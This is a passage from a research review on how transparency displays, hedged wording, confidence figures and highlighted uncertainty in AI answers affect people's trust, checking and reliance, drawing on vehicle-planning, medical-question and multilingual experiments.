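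### Reasons from a more or less reliable agent

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory tested whether the benefit of reasons depends on how often the agent is right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. Throughout the missions, the agent was 90% reliable for about half the participants and 65% reliable for the others, and each participant used one of two displays. Both displays showed the agent's final scores, but only the high-transparency display showed how the agent had calculated them.

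Participants also had to say whether the agent's information was accurate. A hit required answering this correctly and choosing the right vehicle, so the hit rates are not comparable with those from 2024. The rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. With the medium display, people scored fewer hits when the agent was less reliable. With the high display, reliability made no significant difference, presumably because people could see that a given piece of advice was sound even if the agent was often wrong.

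Giving reasons did not protect people from a reliable agent's rare errors. With the high-transparency display, people's correct rejection rate was 76% with the less reliable agent and 65% with the more reliable one. This drop is weaker evidence than the result for hits, because the overall analysis found no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the charts less closely when the agent was usually right, but they did not track where people looked. Trust was higher with the more reliable agent (3.14 out of 5 against 2.30) and did not depend on the display.

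People might examine reasons more closely if they could ask for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 people. Participants requested the high-transparency display on only 39% and 43% of missions. In the first experiment, which recorded how hard each mission seemed, they tended to request it for the harder ones. Having the option did not make them more accurate. The high-transparency display did not significantly improve people's discrimination in either experiment, even when everyone had to use it. In the first, the display varied from one mission to the next, which may have stopped people from developing a method for reading the charts.

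When these results were pooled with four earlier experiments on the task, high transparency did improve discrimination. All of the improvement came from more hits, and people again became more inclined to agree with the agent. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found a benefit from transparency, but people whose trust was inappropriate did not become more accurate when they were told to take their time and check the display.

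Oddly, a display that exposes the agent's mistakes mainly helps people accept its correct advice. A possible reason is that reading a chart is easier than working out the scores, so people make fewer mistakes of their own when the agent is right. But the chart may also make a wrong answer look orderly, so that people catch the error only if they compare it with the map. This could cancel much of the benefit of being able to check the agent's advice.

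### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The designs of these displays drew on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted it from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and anticipates what will happen next. The model divides the information an agent can show into three levels:

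- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty attached to these projections.

An agent might propose sending the aerial vehicle (level 1) because speed matters most and it is the fastest vehicle (level 2). It might add that it expects the journey to take 12 minutes, give or take three because of fog (level 3). Chen and colleagues did not think people always need every level. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

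They also expected workload to rise with transparency, because people would have more to read. In the later vehicle experiments it fell, which Gegoff and colleagues attribute to using icons and charts instead of text. They did not expect transparency to raise trust in general, since showing people that an agent is unreliable ought to make them trust it less. Yet in 2024, trust in an agent that was wrong a quarter of the time rose with transparency, although it remained below the middle of the scale.

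Many experiments are hard to interpret because level 3 contains both projections and uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues on plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Participants saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three, and they performed best with all three. The third display added both projections and uncertainty, so the improvement over the second could have come from either.

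Two other experiments in that paper added uncertainty as a separate last step. In a follow-up to the base-defence study, people performed best when the display included uncertainty, but they took longer to respond as the displays showed more information. In a simulation with a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, adding uncertainty did not improve people's understanding of the robot, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Both experiments estimate the effect of adding uncertainty for people who already have reasons and projections, so they cannot show its effect alone. People who already have the reasons may have little use for information about uncertainty.

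To separate the effects of reasons and a confidence rating, an experimenter needs to test four conditions: neither, reasons alone, the rating alone, and both. The 2024 experiment came close, using the basic table as the condition without reasons. Its negative result for the rating is therefore more informative than a positive result from a display that changed several things at once. However, its charts combined reasoning (level 2) with projected effects (level 3), so the experiment doesn't establish which of them helped.

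The kind of uncertainty also differed. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the agent in the base-defence studies described doubts about its surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This gives the reader something specific to consider, unlike the phrase "somewhat confident".

### How far the benefit of reasons extends

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in fields where mistakes can be dangerous. About half were military. The clearest benefit was in the six studies where people responded to an agent's proposals, as in the vehicle task. People generally judged proposals more accurately with more transparency, and none of these studies found a change in workload. The evidence was moderately positive in five studies where people supervised an agent and stepped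 in when necessary. It was unclear in the six where they only monitored it.

Every study in the review made its displays more transparent by adding information, so the effects of different kinds of information are hard to separate throughout this literature. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, along with greater dependence on the automation. However, the meta-analysis counted confidence ratings as a form of transparency, so its averages don't show whether reasons work better than ratings.

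More information can also make operators worse at monitoring. In one of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, licensed operators monitored an agent as it started up a simulated nuclear power plant. Operators who had separate displays describing everything the agent was doing detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less, possibly because the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. In earlier work, the experimenters had put information about simpler automation next to the relevant components, and it had helped.

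Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent called RoboLeader that recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Giving them a reason for the recommendation, such as dense fog ahead, made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information, such as one hour, removed the benefit, perhaps because participants did not know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The effect of reasons then depended on the person, and people prone to complacency did worse when given reasons.

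Recent experiments with written explanations give less encouraging results than the vehicle charts. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but also seeing its explanation did not improve their accuracy further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions and their self-reported reliance were about the same in all three groups.

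Eye-tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one reason. People given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They accepted as much advice as before and were no more confident. Reading the explanation seems to have replaced checking the plan, much as the plant operators' new screens may have competed with the plant for their attention.

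Written reasons can still help when they point to something a person can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI, and explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. For the buyer of the €9,000 car, this would favour an agent that names the three similar cars behind its estimate over one that only describes its method, provided she looks them up.

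## A chatbot that says it is not sure about a medical question

A chatbot can express doubt without a chart or a rating by beginning its answer with a hedge, a phrase that makes a statement less certain. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges changed how people used an AI system's answers to medical questions.

### Eight questions and hedges placed at random

Their 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drug spironolactone is officially approved as an acne treatment. The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that a search engine wouldn't answer directly. Participants could consult any source. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to web pages. By design, four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

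In one group, 104 people saw the AI's answers without hedges. Another 92 people saw half the answers with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and 94 saw half with impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong.

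| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer is correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Matches the AI when it is right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Matches the AI when it is wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
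| Difference between the last two rates | 21.5 points | 38.0 points | 28.8 points | 42.6 points |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy, and all three changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none were significant. An exploratory analysis of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as they did without hedges.

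People without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. As a rough estimate from the table, an AI without hedges would need to be right on about 75% of such questions for people to do as well as they did without it. With first-person hedges, it would need to be right on about 58%. These estimates assume that people's rates stay the same, but the rates would probably change in practice, since people tend to accept more from a system they find reliable.

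### Why random hedges helped

The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. The first-person group still got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, most likely because the hedges led people to check other sources. People in that group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and they could find wrong answers that way. In the vehicle task, everything people needed for checking was already on the screen, and a low confidence rating added little.

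The hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. In the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of questions with an unhedged one, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with all the AI's answers, although a chance difference between the groups could have contributed. The experiment doesn't measure the value of well-placed hedges, because its hedges were unreliable by design. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites it among the evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust and accuracy. An agent that hedged only its wrong answers should help more than the one tested here.

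Some of the drop in agreement may have come from less direct answers, because each hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of an answer. For example, one question asked whether deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, is a common side effect of the drug Ocella. The unhedged answer began with "Yes" and went on to describe the clot as a serious side effect. With the hedge in place of the "Yes", the answer still described the clot as serious but no longer indicated whether it was common. A hedge at the start also covers the whole answer, whereas highlighting can mark single words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that this choice affects how much people check.

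### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A doctor who says "I'm not sure whether these drugs interact" is describing their own knowledge, so the patient has a reason to ask a pharmacist. If the doctor says "It's not clear whether these drugs interact", the doubt is about the drugs themselves, and the pharmacist may not know either. An impersonal hedge can therefore make further checking seem less worthwhile, even though it expresses doubt about the same claim.

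Participants' explanations of the hedges fit this account. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often thought that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, or that the question was inherently hard (51.5% versus 41.3%). Kim and colleagues draw on research on persuasion to offer a different explanation, that first-person messages engage people more, and both explanations could be right.

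The experiment is better evidence that hedges can make people check the chatbot's answers than that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Of the two hedge groups, only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group without hedges, but the two hedge groups did not differ significantly from each other. When answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They reduced agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant drop, while first-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

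### One phrase, many probabilities

A phrase like "I'm not sure" doesn't specify how unsure the agent is, so readers have to guess the probability. Tao and colleagues give the example "I believe the answer is apple", which they say could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70%.

Suppose an agent tells two buyers "I believe the price is fair", and it is right half the time when it says this. One buyer takes the phrase to mean a 70% chance and pays, while the other takes it to mean 30% and spends an hour comparing listings. The agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points for the first buyer and underconfident by 20 for the second. The phrase misled both buyers, but a researcher who compared their average reading of 50% with the agent's accuracy would find it perfectly calibrated.

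People disagree about how likely "possible" means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares 19 language models with a human benchmark that combines 20 earlier studies. Some people in those studies put "possible" near 0% and others near 50%, so the human average of about 37% describes neither group well. The models' average was about 51%. For most of the other ten expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", the models came close to the human averages, though usually a little above them. They also put the words in the same order as people do. The main obstacle to conveying uncertainty in words seems to be disagreement among readers, which a model can't remove by learning a word's average meaning.

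Even a single reader may take an answer to convey a range of confidence rather than one number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 hedged or confident answers conveyed. For the English answers, the two limits were 23 percentage points apart on average. The researchers therefore represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities, which describes readers' understanding more accurately than a single value would. Because readers understand a hedge as a range, an agent can't use one to tell them that it is 62% sure.

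### Can an agent hedge at the right moments?

To measure how well models hedge, researchers first have to turn phrases into numbers. Tao and colleagues had four language models write 40,000 sentences at different levels of confidence. They collected five human ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 of these sentences and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, roughly half that of GPT-5 on the same task.

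That accuracy applies to the average reader, and the researchers calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each level of confidence, they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the mean. After all their checks, 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained, and the test used only sentences with at least three of these. The tool is useful for comparing models, but an individual reader's rating could easily differ from its estimate by more than 7 points.

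With this tool, they could score hedges on calibration and discrimination like any other confidence signal. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, most models' ordinary wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Telling models to hedge when uncertain helped some of them a great deal. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its expected calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, but it raised GPT-5's AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for percentages instead, its AUROC was 0.72, so it had information about its own errors that its hedges did not convey.

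These models are from 2025, and newer ones may hedge better. Training can also help. Tao and colleagues took a small model, Qwen3-8B, measured how consistently it answered each question, and trained it on sentences whose hedges matched that consistency. On another set of questions, with no instruction to hedge, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

Percentages aren't always the better choice. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models' stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the signals they compared. Hedges did better, repeated sampling did better still, and the probabilities inside the model did best. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The order changed when a sample of the models wrote free answers. Hedges were then slightly better calibrated than the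 internal probabilities, which in free text partly measure fluency.

An agent can also use a hedge differently from how readers understand it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They used it to score the hedges of two models on four sets of questions. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of the eight cases. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the scores did worse than chance, so its more confident phrases tended to go with wrong answers.

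The researchers then used each model's record of right and wrong answers to calculate what its phrases should mean. This improved the scores and needed only one answer per question. The recalculated meanings help a developer whose software reads the hedges, but the buyer will still give "likely" its ordinary meaning. To help her, the developer would have to use the same record to have the agent choose the phrase whose ordinary meaning matches how often it is right.

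Relying on an agent's default wording may be particularly unwise for medical questions, because a frightened patient could get the least help understanding the odds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Jackson and colleagues in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or a user sounded anxious.

### The same hedge in other languages

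People hedge more often in some languages than in others, so a phrase that is a warning in one may be ordinary politeness in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) studied how models use such phrases and how people respond to them. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages, with examples that prompted the models to express certainty or doubt in every answer.

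GPT-4o's wording matched the patterns that linguists have described for each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, such as "I think", compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong phrases made up 42% of its phrases in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. When its wording was strong, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in the other languages.

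The researchers tested how 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese read these phrases in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer. Because the same people took part in both languages, differences between the two languages can't simply reflect one nationality's greater trust in machines.

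People relied on the agent more in Japanese than in English when it used any of these phrases, including the weak ones. This makes sense if Japanese speakers expect hedges in ordinary speech, because a listener who hears "I think" before almost everything has little reason to look anything up. Japanese speakers therefore might not become more cautious if the agent hedged more often.

Rathi and colleagues estimated overreliance by multiplying how often a strongly worded answer was wrong by how often people relied on strong wording. The results for GPT-4o follow.

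| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The estimate is highest for Japanese, but it covers only strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese than in German. At most 41% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers were strongly worded, because 59% were weakly worded. Strongly worded errors that people relied on would be at most 4.8% of all answers in Japanese (0.41 × 11.7%), compared with 5.1% in German and 3.1% in English. Errors with weaker wording would add to each total, perhaps most in Japanese, so the ranking is uncertain. The estimate also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions, so the exact percentages matter less than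 the finding that people respond differently to hedges in different languages.

In the newer ratings by Terranova and colleagues, Japanese speakers gave confident phrases lower probabilities than speakers of the other six languages did, although the bilingual participants in the earlier study had relied on strong wording more in Japanese than in English. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher probabilities than the others did. Terranova and colleagues asked how confident the AI seemed, while the earlier study measured whether people would rely on it. The phrases also differed, and only seven to ten people rated them in each language. Still, the contrast is a reason not to predict reliance from the probability people attach to a phrase. A developer who has tested a hedge in English would still need to test how people act on its translation.

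### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Developers might worry that people will stop using an agent that keeps admitting doubt, even if hedges improve decisions. The medical experiment partly supports this worry. Kim and colleagues found that hedges did not significantly change people's beliefs about whether the system was capable, honest and well-intentioned. But willingness to depend on it fell from 3.25 out of 5 without hedges to 2.91 with first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges it was 3.36, not significantly different from the group without hedges. Since the system was wrong half the time, a little more reluctance to depend on it was probably appropriate.

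Research on communication by scientists, governments and the media provides much more evidence. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without information about uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the individual studies found none. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws in their methods.

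None of this research was designed to answer a question about agents, so applying it to them is an inference. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators. Almost all measured trust immediately after people had read a text, according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a press summary of the review. A daily chatbot user, however, may see hundreds of hedges from the same source and find out which answers were wrong. Still, the review weakens the assumption that any admission of doubt will damage trust.

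An average near zero could also come from opposite effects cancelling out. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by a similarly small amount (0.12). *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. If so, a buyer who badly wants the car might resent a hedge about its price that another buyer would welcome.

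The wording of the admission also matters, and the evidence is less favourable to a phrase like "I'm not sure". Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 10,519 people Covid-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. Stating that uncertainty existed, without saying how much, could lower trust in both. In four earlier experiments reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, a verbal statement raised the perceived uncertainty of figures about twice as much as a numerical range did, compared with giving no information about uncertainty. "I'm not sure" is a verbal statement that gives no quantity, so the encouraging results for ranges may not apply to it.

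*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes evidence that admitting uncertainty may also affect parts of trust differently, making a source seem more honest but less competent. Ratings in the hedging experiment hint at the loss of perceived competence. The AI's rating for being competent and effective was 4.06 without hedges and 3.83 with first-person hedges, while its honesty rating barely differed (3.80 and 3.85). These are small differences on single questions.

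The benefit to trust may come later, when advice turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a Covid-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had first indicated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people who had first received a message that expressed uncertainty. An agent that expresses uncertainty might also keep more of its users' trust after a mistake. The medical experiment could not test this, because it took about 20 minutes and participants rated their trust before the researchers reminded them that some answers might have been wrong.

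## Marking the doubtful parts of a chatbot's answer

An agent may be sure of some claims in an answer and unsure of others. It could mark the doubtful parts instead of hedging the whole answer, so that people know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared marks on single words, on parts of the reasoning and on the whole answer. None of the three made people's decisions more accurate, and two had side effects that designers would probably not want.

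### One answer marked in three ways

The 192 participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and did not work in medicine. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI whose answers were wrong half the time. They could open the links in an answer or search the web in a panel beside it, and the software recorded when they did.

One question asked whether the US regulator approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before approving it for chronic rhinosinusitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the nose and sinuses. The correct answer is yes. The AI answered that asthma came second and gave two paragraphs of plausible reasons, such as a pressing need for sinus treatments. Participants saw this answer in one of four forms, with 48 people in each group:

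- With no marks, they saw only the text and its links.
- With a mark for the whole answer, they also saw a red bar and the words "Uncertainty: 87.0%".
- With marks on the reasoning, they saw a diagram that connected the main claim to statements supporting or attacking it. The claim and each statement had their own percentages.
- With marks on words, they saw a red background behind uncertain words, darker where the uncertainty was higher. Pointing at a word showed its percentage, and a slider set how uncertain a word had to be before it turned red.

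The slider let readers set a boundary that the designers had fixed for the traffic lights in the customer service experiment. The percentages for words came from the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote. For the other two displays, the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was.

| | No marks | Words | Reasoning | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
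| Accepts wrong answers | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference | 31.0 points | 31.3 points | 30.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Final answer is correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

The difference between the two acceptance rates was smallest with the whole-answer mark, but this could be chance, because the researchers found no significant effect of any display on how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. The marks on the reasoning and on the whole answer did significantly lower people's confidence in their own answers. That was probably an improvement, since people were wrong about a third of the time but still rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 when they saw no marks.

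The paper suggests two reasons why accuracy did not rise, though the experiment tested neither. Language models tend to be overconfident, so their marks may not have been informative enough, and the questions may have been too hard for people to answer even after checking. The first reason does not fit the whole-answer marks well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who chose the opposite answer whenever the uncertainty was above 50% would have been right on five of those seven questions. Yet people who saw these figures accepted more than half the wrong answers. They may have taken 87% as a reason for some caution, when on a yes-or-no question it means the answer is probably wrong. One participant complained of not understanding how the AI determined its certainty.

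### Why red words might reassure people

People who saw marks on words agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, and people who saw no marks agreed on 67%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the marks made people more willing to agree without helping them detect errors. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (68% to 78% with marks and 63% to 72% without), and another experiment would be needed to show that the increase is reliable.

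The researchers' explanation, which they did not test, is that marks on words offer "local reassurance". This is plausible because most words in a fluent sentence are predictable, so most of the answer stays unmarked and may look sound. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages within an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Its own method gives the lowest uncertainty to errors that a model repeats every time it answers, so those errors would go unmarked.

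Marks based on word probabilities can also mislead because a word can be improbable without being wrong. A model may split the probability between "pressing" and "urgent" when either would do. The dupilumab answer wrongly puts asthma "after" sinusitis, but a model with the order wrong could still give "after" a high probability. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that models were on average more certain of digits than of ordinary words, and this held for every model and measure of certainty it used. It studied reasoning problems, but if the same is true of medical answers, a wrong dose could be marked as less doubtful than a harmless adjective.

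Marks can work better when they predict what the user will need to edit than when they show token probabilities, which describe how the model chose its words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with suggested code that had no highlights, highlights on the least probable tokens, or highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. With the last kind, they worked faster and made more targeted edits.

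Highlighting doubtful words can make people rely less on a chatbot's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars held. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, words with a probability below about 37% were highlighted in strong red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink. On the reasoning questions, the highlights significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, and the balance between the two did not improve significantly.

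Marking doubtful words therefore raised agreement in one experiment and lowered it in the other, and neither experiment showed that the marks help people separate right advice from wrong. The difference may come from whether people had chosen an answer before they saw the marks. Someone who has already chosen can treat red words as a reason to keep their answer, while someone who hasn't may pay more attention to the words that aren't red. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the only addition that significantly improved the balance was a fixed reminder to verify the advice, and only on the reasoning questions. The reminder would probably have less effect on people who saw it every day.

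### When the display takes the place of a check

Marks on the reasoning had a different side effect, reducing how often people checked the answer. People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI. The researchers think the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. Similarly, one participant said they didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

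People who saw the marks checked less often, but they accepted about as many wrong answers as people without marks. They also chose better which answers to check, searching the web to verify 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones. People without marks showed no significant difference between the two. If this held up elsewhere, the diagram would save time without reducing accuracy.

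However, the same model produced both the answer and the percentages in the diagram, so an error it does not detect can appear in both. A person who checks the answer against the diagram can then miss an error that the web pages could have exposed. The risk is greatest for mistakes to which the model assigns high confidence, and a test with eight questions is unlikely to show how often those occur.

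The experiment also does not show whether the uncertainty marks reduced checking, because the diagram added arguments for and against the answer, which the other displays lacked. Comparing the same diagram with and without percentages would show whether they did. Explanations alone can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations from a language model helped people assess AI answers faster without lowering their overall accuracy, but people relied more on the AI when its answers were lists or summaries. The paper attributes poorer detection of errors to complacency. People may also scrutinise an answer less after an agent has asked them clarifying questions.

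### Marks that are nearly always right

Marking parts of an answer can improve accuracy when the marks are good and people have something to check them against. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people answers about fictional companies, along with the documents the answers were based on. GPT-5 had compared each sentence with the documents and labelled it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. The participants then answered three questions about each topic within five minutes.

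Each person worked through 20 answers with each display.

| | Correct answers | Documents opened per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | – |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% | – |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unverifiable sentences | 87.5% | 12.3 |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of highlight were significantly better than none, although the differences among the three could be due to chance. After trying them all, people tended to rank the richer displays as more useful, with explanations at the top, but their accuracy gave no evidence that explanations were more useful than the display ranked second. People also opened fewer documents when they had explanations, which resembles the effect of the reasoning diagram, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

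These highlights were unusually accurate. GPT-5 marked all 104 sentences with planted problems and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so a reader who checked only the marked sentences would have missed none of the planted problems. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels on half of another 20 answers. People got 79% of the questions right for those answers and 90% for the others. The two halves contained different questions, which may account for some of the gap. But the gap is about as large as the benefit of the highlights in the main experiment, so inaccurate highlights may undo the benefit that accurate ones seem to provide.

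### Factuality indicators under a chatbot's reply

An agent can also leave its text unmarked and add information below it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such additions, which they call factuality indicators. The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

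Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of one question and one reply, about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The reply was either right or wrong. A wrong reply about the drug, for example, recommended starting at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Below the reply was one of the following, or nothing:

- a label reading high or low confidence
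- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- icons for the sources, with a sentence in the reply stating that sources agreed or that the reader should double-check.

The indicators changed first impressions slightly. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Ratings differed about as much between right and wrong replies (3.78 and 3.63), so people had little idea which replies to believe. Labels and source icons earned a little more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

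After the researchers told everyone whether the reply was correct, the differences between indicators disappeared, and people's trust depended mostly on correctness. Trust fell further when a wrong reply had come with high confidence, which Warren and colleagues take as a reason to keep confidence indicators conservative. It may have fallen further partly because high confidence had made people more favourable at first, so their trust started higher.

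The experiment didn't measure behaviour. Participants didn't have to act on a reply and couldn't open a source, so the results don't show whether an indicator would lead people to check more or less. In the survey, people said they most often checked AI answers by looking online or reading the sources, and seldom by asking the AI how confident it was.

Some interviewees took a confidence figure to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. The clearest example of how the figure could replace a check came from one interviewee who believed that high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked" and "verified" the answer, so there would be no need to check it again. Read that way, an 85% figure would discourage checking even if it were perfectly calibrated. Several people switched between meanings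 during a single interview, so a short definition beside the number might not be enough.

### A tool for deciding what to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University started from the observation that people who notice a doubtful passage still have to work out what might be wrong with it and what to do. Their paper, *U-Lens*, presents a tool of the same name that helps people with all three steps in long answers.

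U-Lens first divides an answer into possible targets for checking. A target can be a word, a sentence, a longer passage or the relation between two statements. For example, one sentence may say that an object was first detected in 1968 after an earlier sentence said it was observed in 1054. For most targets, a statistical model uses signals recorded while the answer was being written to estimate the probability that the claim has factual support. U-Lens subtracts this probability from 1 to get a priority, so a claim with a 30% chance of support has a priority of 0.70. For relations, it uses a language model's confidence that the two statements may conflict. The researchers had a language model with web search label 7,059 targets from 150 answers, then used 120 of the answers to train the statistical model and the other 30 to test it.

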